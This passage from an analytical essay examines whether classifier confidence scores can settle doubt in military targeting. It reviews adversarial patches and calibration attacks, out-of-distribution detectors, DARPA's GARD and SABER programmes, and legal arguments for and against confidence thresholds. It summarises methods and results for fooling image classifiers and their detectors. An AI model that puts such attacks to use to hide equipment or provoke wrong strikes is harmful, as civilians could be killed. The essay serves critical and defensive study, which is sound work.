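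An army might want its enemy to strike a bus because the deaths would reduce the enemy's political support. It might also put a pattern on hundreds of ordinary lorries so that the enemy's software classified them as launchers, which would be cheaper than building hundreds of dummies. Amoroso and colleagues add that manipulated inputs could cause friendly fire. Their safeguard is a human operator, who would never mistake a bus for an ostrich. This works only if the operator looks at the picture and trusts it over the label, and the confidence rule makes that less likely.

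### Attacks on the score itself

The confidence rule is also vulnerable to attacks on confidence alone. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) altered images so that a network kept its answer but became much more or much less confident in it. One version of the attack used only the network's outputs, without access to its weights.

| Images | Labels correct | Average score, unaltered | After raising | After lowering |
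|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 100 labels | 88.1% | 0.916 | 0.996 | 0.465 |
| Photographs, 101 categories | 96.6% | 0.936 | 0.992 | 0.605 |
| German traffic signs | 97.2% | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.591 |

Raising the scores is harmful even though most of the labels are right and arguably deserve a high score. In the first row, about 12% of the labels are wrong. Even if every correct label scored 1, the wrong ones would have to average at least 0.96 for the overall average to reach 0.996. A threshold of 0.95 would therefore stop hardly any errors. The usual accuracy test would show no change, because the attack leaves every label the same.

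The attack that Obadinma and colleagues call maximum miscalibration does the most damage. It raises the score when the label is wrong and lowers it when the label is right, so the attacker has to know which labels are wrong. On the 100-label photographs, it raised the expected calibration error from 0.052 to 0.606. High scores then become a sign of error, so using the confidence rule would be worse than ignoring the scores.

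Lowering a score took fewer queries than raising one. Starting from images with scores around 0.9, a typical attack on the 100-label network needed about 6 queries to lower the score by 0.1 and 31 to raise it towards 1. Someone with the system in hand could easily make that many queries. Methods that usually detect altered images also did worse on these attacks. One that perfectly separated ordinary attacks from clean images performed close to chance on the score-raising attack, though it did well against another version that used the network's internal details.

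Similar attacks work on networks that classify things other than pictures. Graph neural networks, for example, classify items by their links to other items. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) raised their confidence scores to nearly 1 by adding or removing links. Lowering the scores was harder because the label often changed before the score had fallen far.

Calibration cannot protect against these inputs, because engineers check it on test images that nobody selected for their scores, while an opponent selects inputs that score highly. In the earlier formula for decoys, the opponent tries to bring d, the rate at which misleading objects pass the threshold, as close to 1 as possible. If the threshold is published or the opponent infers it, the opponent also knows how far the score has to move.

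### From the laboratory to the field

*Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, acknowledges that this evidence has a serious weakness because researchers have mostly demonstrated such attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and had full access to the AI. Sceptics argue that a pattern has to survive printing, weather, distance and motion before it reaches the network, and that the opponent usually won't know which network that is.

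In two recent studies, researchers printed patterns, placed them on or around vehicles and filmed them from above. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, put a poster of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car's roof or laid strips on the ground around the car. They then divided the detector's average score for the car with the pattern by its average score without it, so a ratio of 0.25 means that the score fell to a quarter of its usual value. Where a range of ratios is given, it covers different cars.

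| Camera height | Position of the pattern | Conditions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 40 m | Roof | Parked in shade | 0.197–0.255 |
| About 40 m | Roof | Parked in sun | 0.251–0.285 |
| About 40 m | Roof | Moving | 0.286–0.343 |
| About 40 m | Ground | Parked in sun | 0.429–0.748 |
| About 60 m | Roof | Parked in sun | 0.509–0.746 |

The strips on the ground worked best in the digital tests, cutting the score by 85.5%, but worst on a real street. At a height of 60 metres, direct sun weakened the roof pattern considerably, though one car parked in the shade still had a ratio of 0.208. Part of the effect came from just covering the roof, since a random pattern also lowered the score by 29% in the digital tests.

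Even the smallest of these reductions in score could hide a car from a system with a strict threshold. If the car normally scored 0.95, a ratio of 0.75 would lower its score to about 0.71. Raising the threshold to protect civilians therefore also makes it easier to hide from the system.

However, the test favoured the attacker, because Woo and Lee had complete knowledge of the detector, an older design called YOLOv3, and used cars under their own control. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, set stricter conditions. They printed a chart of 216 colours to find out which ones their printer could reproduce, and limited each decal to one flat panel of a vehicle. They optimised the decals against two networks, tested them on others as well, and compared every result with that of another decal of the same size.

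In simulation, the extra effect of the optimised pattern reached about 0.12 on one network that labels images pixel by pixel, but never exceeded 0.026 on any of the four detectors. Most of the apparent success against detectors came from having an object on the roof, whatever its pattern. Printed decals showed no effect in real images, but the test was so small that the true rate could have been as high as 0.133. That is above the simulated figure, so the result is weak evidence that the attack fails.

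Earlier physical tests also gave conflicting results. Shrestha and colleagues cite a study by Hartnett and others that found overhead attacks much harder than previous work had suggested, and another by Du and others in which patches on and near cars transferred to the real world.

The opponent controls less of the image as the camera moves farther away. At 5.6 centimetres of ground per pixel, the resolution Shrestha and colleagues used, a decal two metres wide is about 36 pixels wide in the image. Its pattern was 256 squares wide, so each pixel blends an area about seven squares wide and fine detail disappears. At 20 centimetres per pixel, the decal is 10 pixels wide.

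A printed decal can change colours strongly. If it shifts each pixel value it covers by 0.5 and covers 36 by 36 pixels in three colours, the wrong label in the simple classifier above could gain about 19, far more than the 3 it needed. With 10 by 10 pixels it could gain only 1.5, and "lorry" would remain the top label. A higher-flying drone or a cheaper camera therefore weakens the attack, but also gives the network less information about the real vehicle.

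Viewing angle also matters. A drone overhead has a clear view of a roof decal, but one approaching low from the side may hardly see it. Athalye and colleagues covered the whole turtle with a pattern for this reason, and found that a pattern has to be more noticeable to work over a wider range of views. An army that doesn't mind conspicuous paint could accept the more noticeable pattern.

### Knowledge and transfer

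An opponent rarely has the exact network running on an enemy drone. They could recover it from a drone that lands more or less intact, unless the designers had protected the software well. Without the network, the opponent has to build the pattern on a substitute network and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real system.

Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to fool one network sometimes fool another of a different size. Altered digits that always fooled one network with hidden layers fooled a second such network 20.3% of the time, and those that always fooled the second fooled the first 6.6% of the time. Stronger random noise fooled neither. In tests by Obadinma and colleagues, a score-lowering attack built on a vision transformer lowered that network's average score to 0.404. The same altered images reduced the average score of a network with a different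 design from 0.916 to 0.780. Averaging the two networks did not remove the effect, although averaging does help with blurred or snowy images.

Transfer probably works better for hiding a target than for creating a false one. Any wrong label or low score will hide a tank, but passing a bus off as an armoured personnel carrier requires the unknown network to give that particular label a high score. Alcorn and colleagues saw this difference with strange poses, where other networks also misclassified nearly every image but rarely gave the same wrong label.

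The sceptics seem to be right that an opponent who knows little about the network will usually get unreliable results against a classifier that views targets from the air. Plywood and paint are simpler and also fool people. The aerial tests described here all used patterns meant to hide vehicles. None measured how often a printed pattern on a civilian vehicle makes a classifier give it a chosen military label. That attack is the most dangerous to civilians, and the closest physical evidence for it is a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle.

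Some attacks avoid the physical obstacles. Amoroso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used a cheap projector to change the light on a stop sign. People could hardly notice the change, but an AI system read the sign as a 30-mph speed limit. An opponent who could tamper with the video link would not need to print anything and could use small digital changes like those that fooled GoogLeNet.

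### What defences achieve

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the network as it learns and train it to label the altered inputs correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the remaining errors still had an average confidence score of 0.814. Training with random noise instead left at least 86.2% of the altered digits mislabelled.

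Networks have since become much harder to fool. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks them by accuracy under a standard set of attacks that may change each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its full range, which a person would struggle to notice. In early 2025, the best networks for ImageNet correctly labelled a little under 80% of unaltered photographs but only about 60% of those altered by the attacks.

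*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined four adversarially trained networks and 17 more from the leaderboard, and found that networks that resist these small changes can still sort images differently from people. Adversarial training also does not add "drilling rig" to a network's list of labels.

Adversarial training can also make networks perform worse on ordinary images. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, review cases in which accuracy fell by up to 20%, and one in which an object detector's performance fell by 36%. Other defences look for patches in an image and cover them, but an opponent can design new patches to get past the search. Methods that offer a mathematical guarantee may have to run the network thousands of times for each frame, which a small drone can't do.

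ARMOR is a less demanding defence for detectors with fewer than 1,000 training images. Engineers black out the background around vehicles in some training images and place patches of random colours on the vehicles, so the network has to learn to recognise a car without relying on its surroundings or any one part of its surface. Detectors trained this way still scored above 0.90 on clean images. On cars carrying adversarial patches, they scored up to 0.32 higher than detectors with the best earlier defences, and tests with printed patches confirmed the gain. Analysts could therefore see cars that a patch had hidden, though a threshold as strict as 0.95 might still exclude them. The defence addresses only patches that hide vehicles, and the tests used cars seen by a fixed camera above a street.

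Defences against score attacks can make a weapon more likely to act on a wrong label. Obadinma and colleagues compared many defences, and one of their own, compression scaling, performed best overall. It moves low scores into a higher range, because they assumed that an attack does most harm to an accurate classifier by lowering its scores. That assumption is sensible for a photo library, but on a drone the method would push doubtful labels, including wrong ones, towards the threshold. A 2020 method that they describe suits a drone better, because it trains the network to give altered images low scores so that a filter can remove them.

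### GARD and SABER

DARPA launched its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019. In its programme description, DARPA called the field "increasingly pessimistic" because defences might prove much harder to develop than attacks (quoted in Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense*, 2019). Defences at the time usually worked against only one type of attack. GARD aimed to find broader ones and test them in realistic scenarios.

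DARPA's *GARD* lists the programme's public releases: a platform for testing defences, a toolbox for attacking and protecting models, a collection of images for studying physical patches, and a set of deliberately imperfect defences for researchers to practise on. These tools make it harder to claim that a defence works after testing it only against a weak attack, but they do not themselves make a military classifier safe.

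As the programme was ending in 2024, DARPA passed some of its defences to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, called them state of the art. Turek warned that a sticker could make software mistake a tank for a school bus. He gave no figures for how well the defences worked on a fielded system.

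DARPA's next programme, SABER, tests attacks outside the laboratory. It is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack self-driving ground vehicles and then drones over 24 months. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the attackers will receive varying amounts of information about the system and must consider several sensors at once, including cameras and lidar on the ground vehicle and ordinary and thermal cameras on the drone. Most published experiments leave out these conditions, and a paper pattern that works on a colour camera may be invisible to a thermal one.

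SABER's scope also extends beyond the network. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that an opponent could manipulate the surroundings, the sensors or the data links, and that researchers had concentrated too much on the model. A confidence rule therefore needs more than a robust classifier, because a tampered image could reach the classifier without the score showing any sign of tampering.

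The work is still under way. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract in February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests, so its work could continue into 2028.

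## Detecting unfamiliar inputs before the score is used

Engineers have proposed a second test for unfamiliar inputs that receive high scores. Before anyone uses the drone's label, a program checks whether the image resembles the training data. If it does not, the system withholds the label regardless of its confidence score, so the analyst would not receive the drilling rig's 0.98 result as a detection.

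An out-of-distribution detector is a program that flags unfamiliar inputs before the network's score is used. Engineers can add most detectors to a trained network without retraining it. The detector computes a number for each image, here called the familiarity score, and flags the image if that number falls below a cut-off.

### The price of a cut-off

Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything a drone might film, so engineers usually set the cut-off using only familiar images, at a value that 95% of those images pass. The system then withholds the label for one in twenty ordinary launchers, but it also blocks labels for some of the rigs, cranes and other objects that the classifier never learned.

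Researchers report the share of unfamiliar inputs that still pass at this setting. They also report separation, the chance that a random familiar input has a higher familiarity score than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives a separation of 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) loosely rates 0.9 or more as excellent. The table shows what 0.9 means if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

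| Familiar inputs rejected | Unfamiliar inputs that pass |
|---|---|
| 1% | 70% |
| 5% | 43% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 3% |

Moving the cut-off only moves the army from one row to another. To improve both columns, it needs a detector with better separation.

Unfamiliar objects may also be rare, in which case most warnings are false alarms. Suppose the drone films 1,000 vehicles of kinds the classifier was trained on and 20 of other kinds. At the 5% setting, the detector flags 50 of the familiar vehicles and about 11 of the unfamiliar ones, so more than four in five flags are false alarms. The detector still misses about nine unfamiliar vehicles.

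### Familiarity scores from the logits

The simplest familiarity score is the confidence score itself, which Hendrycks and Gimpel tested and later methods used as a baseline. Their digit classifier gave high scores to inputs that were not digits, averaging 0.91 for random noise and 0.92 for printed letters. Real digits usually scored higher, so the separation was 0.90 for noise and 0.85 for letters. They concluded that the score is misleading on its own but useful when compared with scores on familiar images.

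This baseline cannot stop an unfamiliar object that scores as high as a real launcher. Part of the trouble is that softmax ignores the overall size of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the size. With the sign chosen so that higher means more familiar, it is

F = ln[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

The table applies it to the three-label classifiers used earlier.

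| Input | Logits (launcher, lorry, bus) | Confidence score | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 5, 2, 1 | 0.936 | 5.07 |
| Same gaps, all logits 10 lower | −5, −8, −9 | 0.936 | −4.93 |
| Empty lorry on a clear day | 1, 3, 1 | 0.79 | 3.24 |
| Drilling rig | 6.10, 2.15, −0.70 | 0.98 | 6.12 |

The first two inputs have the same confidence score, but F shows that the second fits every label badly. In a real case from Liu and colleagues, a familiar photograph and a picture of a house number had confidence scores of 1.0 and 0.99 but F values of 11.19 and 7.11. Across six collections of unfamiliar images, using F instead of the confidence score reduced the share that passed at the 95% setting from 51% to 33%. The share fell from 31% to 8% for one collection of scenes, but only from 59% to 53% for textures.

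F does not flag the rig as unfamiliar, because the long mast produces a large "rocket launcher" logit. The rig therefore looks more familiar than an ordinary lorry, and any cut-off that withheld the rig's label would also withhold the lorry's. Inputs scaled far beyond the training data cause the same problem, since their logits grow and F grows with them.

### Distance from the training images

Other detectors look at the features that the network computes just before the logits. An older method summarises the training images of each label as a bell-shaped cloud of features and measures how far a new image lies from the nearest cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that real features do not follow this shape and compared new images with individual training images instead. Their method has five steps:

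1. Run every training image through the finished network and store its list of features.
2. Divide each list by its length, so that only the proportions among the features count.
3. Compute the same kind of list for the new image.
4. Measure the straight-line distance from the new list to every stored list, and sort the distances from smallest to largest.
5. Take the k-th smallest distance, and flag the image if it exceeds the cut-off.

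With k = 1, the result depends only on the closest training image. A larger k makes one odd training image matter less, and Sun and colleagues used k = 50 with 50,000 training images. Modern search software finds the neighbours in milliseconds.

The next table shows the share of unfamiliar images that passed when the network was trained to recognize ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The average covers five collections.

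| Method | House numbers | Scenes | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 60% | 62% | 66% | 58% |
| F | 54% | 43% | 55% | 38% |
| Bell-shaped clouds | 9% | 84% | 23% | 38% |
| Nearest neighbours | 28% | 48% | 27% | 29% |
| Nearest neighbours, contrastive training | 2% | 23% | 8% | 11% |

Contrastive training, used in the last row, pulls the features of images with the same label together and pushes other images away. The detector in the row for bell-shaped clouds did well on house numbers but let five in six scenes through, so testing on only one kind of unfamiliar image can be misleading.

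In the invented three-feature classifier, the rig's features are 0.08 from an ordinary launcher's after step 2, and the boldly striped launcher's are 0.24 away. A cut-off of 0.1 would accept the rig as familiar and flag the striped launcher, the real weapon, as unfamiliar.

### Outliers, disagreement and evidence

Training on images of other things, described earlier as a way to lower confidence scores, also improves detectors. This is called outlier exposure, and Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that a neighbouring field developed the same idea under the name of background modelling. When Liu and colleagues added many web pictures to the training and penalised high values of F for them, 3.3% of unfamiliar test images passed the detector, compared with 8.5% for the usual form of outlier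 exposure, which pushes the confidence scores towards an even split across the classes.

These gains depend on which outliers the engineers choose. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as outliers. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In another test, outlier exposure cut accuracy on familiar objects under changed conditions by more than 10%. A drone trained this way might reject more cranes but mislabel more lorries in snow.

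Disagreement among several networks can also serve as a familiarity score, on the theory that separately trained networks will differ on things none of them has learned. Li and colleagues object that more training data makes the networks agree even on unfamiliar objects. In their test of the last-layer Bayesian method described earlier, adding familiar images narrowed the range of plausible weights and worsened detection, until it performed almost like an ordinary network.

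An evidential network reports an amount of evidence for each label. If the amounts for K labels are e₁ to e_K, all of them zero or more, a common measure of its uncertainty is

u = K / (K + e₁ + … + e_K)

For three labels with evidence of 57, 2 and 1, u is 0.05. With no evidence for any label, u is 1, whereas softmax would have to divide a total of 1 among the labels. DAIS, a joint British and American defence research alliance, recommends such networks for target classification in *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. It reports that they detect unfamiliar test samples and that accuracy rises when the system defers the most uncertain cases. The tests used simulated and academic data, and DAIS says researchers still need suitable military data. A rig's mast could still count as evidence for "rocket launcher", just as it raises the logit.

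These approaches are hard to compare because each measures uncertainty differently. Manchingal treats this as an obstacle to choosing a model for safety-critical work and proposes a common metric.

### The Navy and Air Force radar study

US Navy and Air Force researchers tested a nearest-neighbour detector on radar images of military vehicles. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) examined whether an image's distance from the training data also indicates whether its label is wrong.

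The training images were simulations of ten vehicle types from MSTAR, a collection of measured radar images from the 1990s. The team trained 50 networks, identical except for their random starting weights, on 806 images simulated at viewing angles of 13.5° to 16.5° below the horizontal. They added heavy random noise to the images during training, which raised the share of a set of measured images that the networks labelled correctly from 11–26% to 73–92% in the initial search for the best noise level.

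The team set the cut-off to flag about 1% of noisy simulated images, then tested it on six sets of images. They published detailed flagging results for four networks, chosen to span the range of accuracy. The table gives the lowest and highest results among these four for k = 1.

| Images | Number | Flagged | Labels right, unflagged | Labels right, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 10,000 | 1.3–1.6% | 94.0–96.4% | 69.2–82.7% |
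| Simulated, without noise | 1,345 | 48.3–92.0% | 83.2–99.9% | 91.7–98.3% |
| Measured, 13.5–17.5° | 1,345 | 15.8–32.1% | 76.3–91.7% | 52.2–77.8% |
| Measured, about 30°, two vehicle types | 114 | 81.6–95.6% | 35.7–100% | 25.0–79.8% |
| Photographs of everyday objects | 7,200 | 100% | no correct label | no correct label |
| Random noise | 7,200 | 100% | no correct label | no correct label |

All four networks flagged every photograph and every noise image. One network also flagged 92% of the simulated images without noise, though it labeled the flagged images correctly more often (91.7%) than the rest (83.2%). Heavy noise in training had made clean images unusual but not hard to label.

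On measured images taken from shallow angles, wrong labels were between 1.6 and 2.7 times as common among flagged images as among unflagged ones, depending on the network. For the most accurate of the four networks, withholding the 432 flagged labels would have removed 96 wrong labels and 336 right ones. Accuracy would have risen from 87.2% on all the images to 91.7% on the remaining ones, which would still have included 76 wrong labels.

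At about 30°, where a vehicle's radar shadow is much shorter, the share of flagged images was a poor guide to any particular network's reliability. One network flagged 88% of the images and labelled 26% of the full set correctly, while another flagged 96% and labelled 81% correctly. Across all 50 networks, average accuracy on these images ranged from 10.5% to 95.6%, although the networks had the same design and training images. The share of unflagged images had practically no correlation with accuracy (0.02). At shallow angles the correlation was 0.36, which is unlikely to be chance but accounts for only about 13% of the variation in accuracy between networks.

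Rainey and colleagues concluded that their detector is not a good substitute for measuring whether a network can do its task, and they report that a different method based on the same features led to a similar conclusion. The 30° test used only 114 images, and the figures for unflagged images come from just 5 to 21 of them per network. The radar images also included no vehicles outside the ten types the networks were trained on. A measured image of a drilling rig would have tested the case that matters most to civilians, an input somewhere between a known launcher and a photograph of a household object.

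### Close resemblances and changing recipes

Other experiments cover unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones. With contrastive training, the nearest-neighbour method of Sun and colleagues accepted only 2% of house numbers as familiar, but 39% of photographs of a hundred other kinds of object. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet with detectors that use the logits. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average, and for pictures of striped patterns they did no better than guessing. Detection improved only slowly with larger networks and more training data. On a hard set of unfamiliar objects, even the largest network fell more than 5 points short of perfect separation on a 100-point scale, and no detector using its features could have closed that gap.

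Detectors also reject familiar but ambiguous scenes. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects that each have their own label, and a network divides its confidence among those labels. Li and colleagues found a separation of only about 0.6 between such photographs and truly unfamiliar ones. A detector could therefore reject an image of a launcher parked between a lorry and a bus because the network was trained to recognise all three.

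A detector that works with one version of a classifier may do worse after an update. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 networks that had the same design and learned from ImageNet, but by different training methods. Detection improved with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard network, and then declined slightly. Some techniques that raise accuracy, such as training on blends of two photographs, squeeze the features together, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. No detector was best for every network. An army that installs a more accurate classifier would need to test the detector again.

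Li and colleagues object to these detectors, as they do to the training remedies, because an object can have unusual features or be hard to label without coming from outside the training distribution. They also describe a conflict between recognising objects and detecting changed conditions. A good classifier ignores fog and viewing angle so that it can still recognise a lorry, but this removes the signals that would reveal the change. The reverse problem appeared in the radar study, where the classifier's features changed when noise was absent even though its labels remained correct.

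One alternative is to train a separate model to estimate how probable each image is among familiar ones, and to treat improbable images as unfamiliar. But deciding whether an image is unfamiliar requires comparing that probability with the image's probability among unfamiliar ones, which the model doesn't estimate. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, making such a model fit the familiar data better made it worse at detection.

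### When detection is learnable

Some of these failures might disappear with enough data. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) worked out when they would. They call detection learnable if some method, trained only on familiar examples, can get as close as desired to the lowest achievable error given enough of them. The same method must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

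If the two groups overlap, detection is not learnable in general. A blurred image that could equally well show a launcher or a rig belongs to both groups, and the best decision depends on how common rigs are, which can't be learned from images of launchers. Fang and colleagues also proved impossibility results for groups that do not overlap. A new image that falls in a gap between the training images could show a launcher nobody had photographed or another kind of machine. They proved that in this case, for a basic type of network, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a colour image 224 pixels square can take 256 to the power of 150,528 forms, far more than any training set could come close to covering.

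Results are better when unfamiliar inputs are far from familiar ones. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is learnable for images that differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses a looser definition of learnability, which lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case. It disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper by showing that, even under this definition, separation between familiar and unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee that detection is learnable.

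Garov and Chaudhuri then assumed that every unfamiliar input is more than some fixed distance τ from every familiar one. Their general method accepts an input only if no unfamiliar group could contain it. Under this assumption, it accepts any input within τ of a training example, which is the nearest-neighbour test with k = 1 and a cut-off of τ. No unfamiliar input passes, and with enough training examples, nearly all familiar inputs do. If the familiar inputs also fit within a region of known size, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples this takes.

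This helps explain why detectors can do well on photographs and noise but badly on close lookalikes. Before relying on the guarantee, an army would have to establish that every civilian machine the drone might film differs from every launcher by a minimum distance. It cannot establish this from launcher images alone, however many it collects, and decoy builders try to reduce the distance to zero.

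### Attacks on the detector

An opponent can design an input to fool the detector as well as the classifier. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) showed that changes too small to alter what an image shows easily fooled the leading detectors of the time. Training on altered images, both familiar and unfamiliar, greatly improved resistance. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) tested detectors against changes of up to 8/255 and up to 4/255 of the brightness range, and its own method held up well in both tests.

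An opponent can manipulate the familiarity score in either direction. Raising it lets an unfamiliar object through, and lowering it makes the system withhold the label of a real launcher. An opponent can therefore hide equipment by triggering the safety check, without changing the classifier's label. Many such inputs could also overwhelm the people who review flagged cases.

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, found that current detectors remain highly vulnerable to attack. Two well-known methods adjust each image before scoring it, one to raise the network's confidence and the other to lower it. Each resists attacks in one direction but not in the other.

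Their own method, ROSS, makes a number of copies of the image, adds different random noise to each and computes a familiarity score for every copy. It then takes the median score m and the typical deviation from the median, s. Scores for unfamiliar images tend to jump about more when noise is added. The final score is

min(c, m) + max(0, m − c) × (1 + λ/s)

where c is the value that 95% of familiar images exceed and λ sets the size of the bonus for stability. With invented values of c = 5 and λ = 1, an image with a median of 6 and a deviation of 0.1 scores 16, while one with the same median and a deviation of 1 scores only 7. An image with a median below 5 gets no bonus, however stable it is. This matters because some very unfamiliar images have scores that are steady but low.

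Under attack, ROSS separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than earlier methods, by up to 40 points on a 100-point scale. Adding more noise to the copies makes the method more resistant to attack but less effective on unaltered images. The network also has to process every copy, which uses up computing power on a small drone. The attacks were digital changes to small photographs, and laboratory attacks like these often fail when printed or viewed from a distance.

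### What detectors do well

Safety engineers have a more modest use for detectors, which can signal during operation that a system has left the conditions in which they have shown it is safe to use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls these conditions the operational design domain. The evidence for safety no longer applies outside them. The paper's example is a driverless car built for Europe that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. The engineers must also decide beforehand what the system does after an alert and how they will investigate the cause.

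A detector can warn that conditions have changed without judging each label correctly. The radar networks flagged between 1.3% and 1.6% of images like those used in training and more than 80% of images at about 30°. A commander who saw such a rise within a few minutes would know that the angle, terrain or sensor was no longer what the engineers had tested. The clean simulated images caused a similar rise while accuracy stayed high, so the rise would be a reason to check the system's labels rather than evidence that they were wrong.

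Individual flags are useful too, particularly for inputs far from the training data. A detector can reject a frame of static from a failing radio link, or a picture from the wrong camera, before anyone sees the classifier's label. For less obvious cases, Hendrycks and Gimpel suggested passing difficult examples to a person, as a medical system might do with an unclear scan. If the detector flagged the drilling rig, an analyst would look at the picture. The flag would also give an attacker a reason to verify the target, whatever the flag's exact legal weight. An autonomous weapon has no analyst to consult, so its designers would have to make a flag prevent the strike and accept that this will sometimes spare a real launcher.

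## Why a high score does not show that doubt is absent

No training method or detector guarantees a low score for an unfamiliar object, so an army that adopts the confidence rule will sometimes treat a wrong label as settled. These errors alone do not refute the rule, because soldiers also mistake lorries for launchers and the law forgives some of their mistakes. The main question is whether a score above a threshold can remove doubt, and several lawyers have come close to saying that it can.

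### The case for a threshold

Unlike a soldier's private doubt, a confidence threshold is written down before the attack. Two analysts may disagree about the same picture of a drilling rig, and a court can hardly reconstruct how sure either was. A threshold gives the same result for the same image every time, engineers can test it on thousands of pictures, and the army can tighten it on every drone at once if it proves too lax.

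Vestner comes closest to stating the rule outright. He argues that doubt is closely linked to uncertainty, which software can express as the probability that a target is legitimate, so armed forces must define the exact level that corresponds to an absence of doubt. Vestner offers 80% as an example and 50% as the minimum, and would let the level vary with the situation, the target and the expected harm to civilians. He adds that allies would probably share their figures, which could make the law more precise. Much of this is a prediction about what armies will do, but Vestner also says they need a threshold.

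Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, had already imagined an autonomous weapon with a programmed level of doubt. Its software would assign values to sensor readings, rating a target small enough to be a child as much less likely to be a combatant and one that had just launched a missile as more likely. The weapon would hold fire once doubt reached a preset level. A commander could set a stricter limit for a quiet district than for an active battlefield. The weapon could also wait before firing, since it has no life of its own to protect. Schmitt and Thurnher expected such algorithms to be very hard to build. They compared the thresholds to rules of engagement, the orders that govern when soldiers may fire, and left the legal judgement to the commander who sends the weapon out.

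Roboticists with US Army funding had built a similar software prototype by 2009. The robot's perception system gives everything it detects a class, such as "combatant", and a measure of certainty. Commanders set a threshold for each class before the mission. Below the threshold, the robot may not fire, but it can manoeuvre for a better look. The roboticists assumed the measure of certainty would be accurate and left the method of producing it to later work.

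Some lawyers hold that only a person can doubt, so only a person can apply the presumption of civilian status. The most developed legal defence of confidence thresholds, Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), replies that the presumption prescribes what must happen when information is insufficient, not who must apply it. On this view, a weapon that holds fire whenever its confidence in a match is below a set level gives effect to the presumption, and whether that level is high enough is a question about the quality of the system. Sari adds that the system must be able to verify targets to the standard the law requires.

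The national standards that Sari collects are all expressed in words, such as "substantial doubt", not as classifier scores. NATO doctrine sets some requirements in advance for the sensors that find targets, including how accurately they must locate an object. These requirements concern the quality of the data and do not settle any object's status.

The argument against the confidence rule does not assume that only people can doubt. Vestner's threshold applies to the probability that a target is legitimate, and a classifier's score is not that probability. Sari's condition concerns a system that can verify, and a high score does not show that the system has met it.

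### From a label to a lawful target

The duty of verification applies to the particular object an attacker is about to strike. Sari points out that an attacker can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. The drilling rig's score of 0.98 reflects only how far "rocket launcher" leads the other five labels, so it does not resolve an attacker's doubt about what the machine is.

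To get from the score to a probability that the rig is a lawful target, an attacker needs at least two more numbers:

P(lawful target) = P(on the list) × P(label right, if on the list) × P(lawful target, if label right)

Suppose the score is perfectly calibrated for listed objects, so the middle term is 0.98. An analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that the machine is on the list, and 85% of the launchers in the area are intact weapons rather than wrecks. The product is 0.75, which is below the 80% in Vestner's example even though the score is above a threshold of 0.95.

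A defender of the rule could reply that engineers should calibrate the whole chain by comparing scores with how often the objects turned out to be lawful targets, then setting the threshold from the result. This would help an army considerably and weaken most of the objections here. But it would require knowledge that the classifier does not have, because engineers would need confirmed cases from the area in question, with objects in the proportions that occur there. The calibration would also go out of date as soon as the enemy set out decoys.

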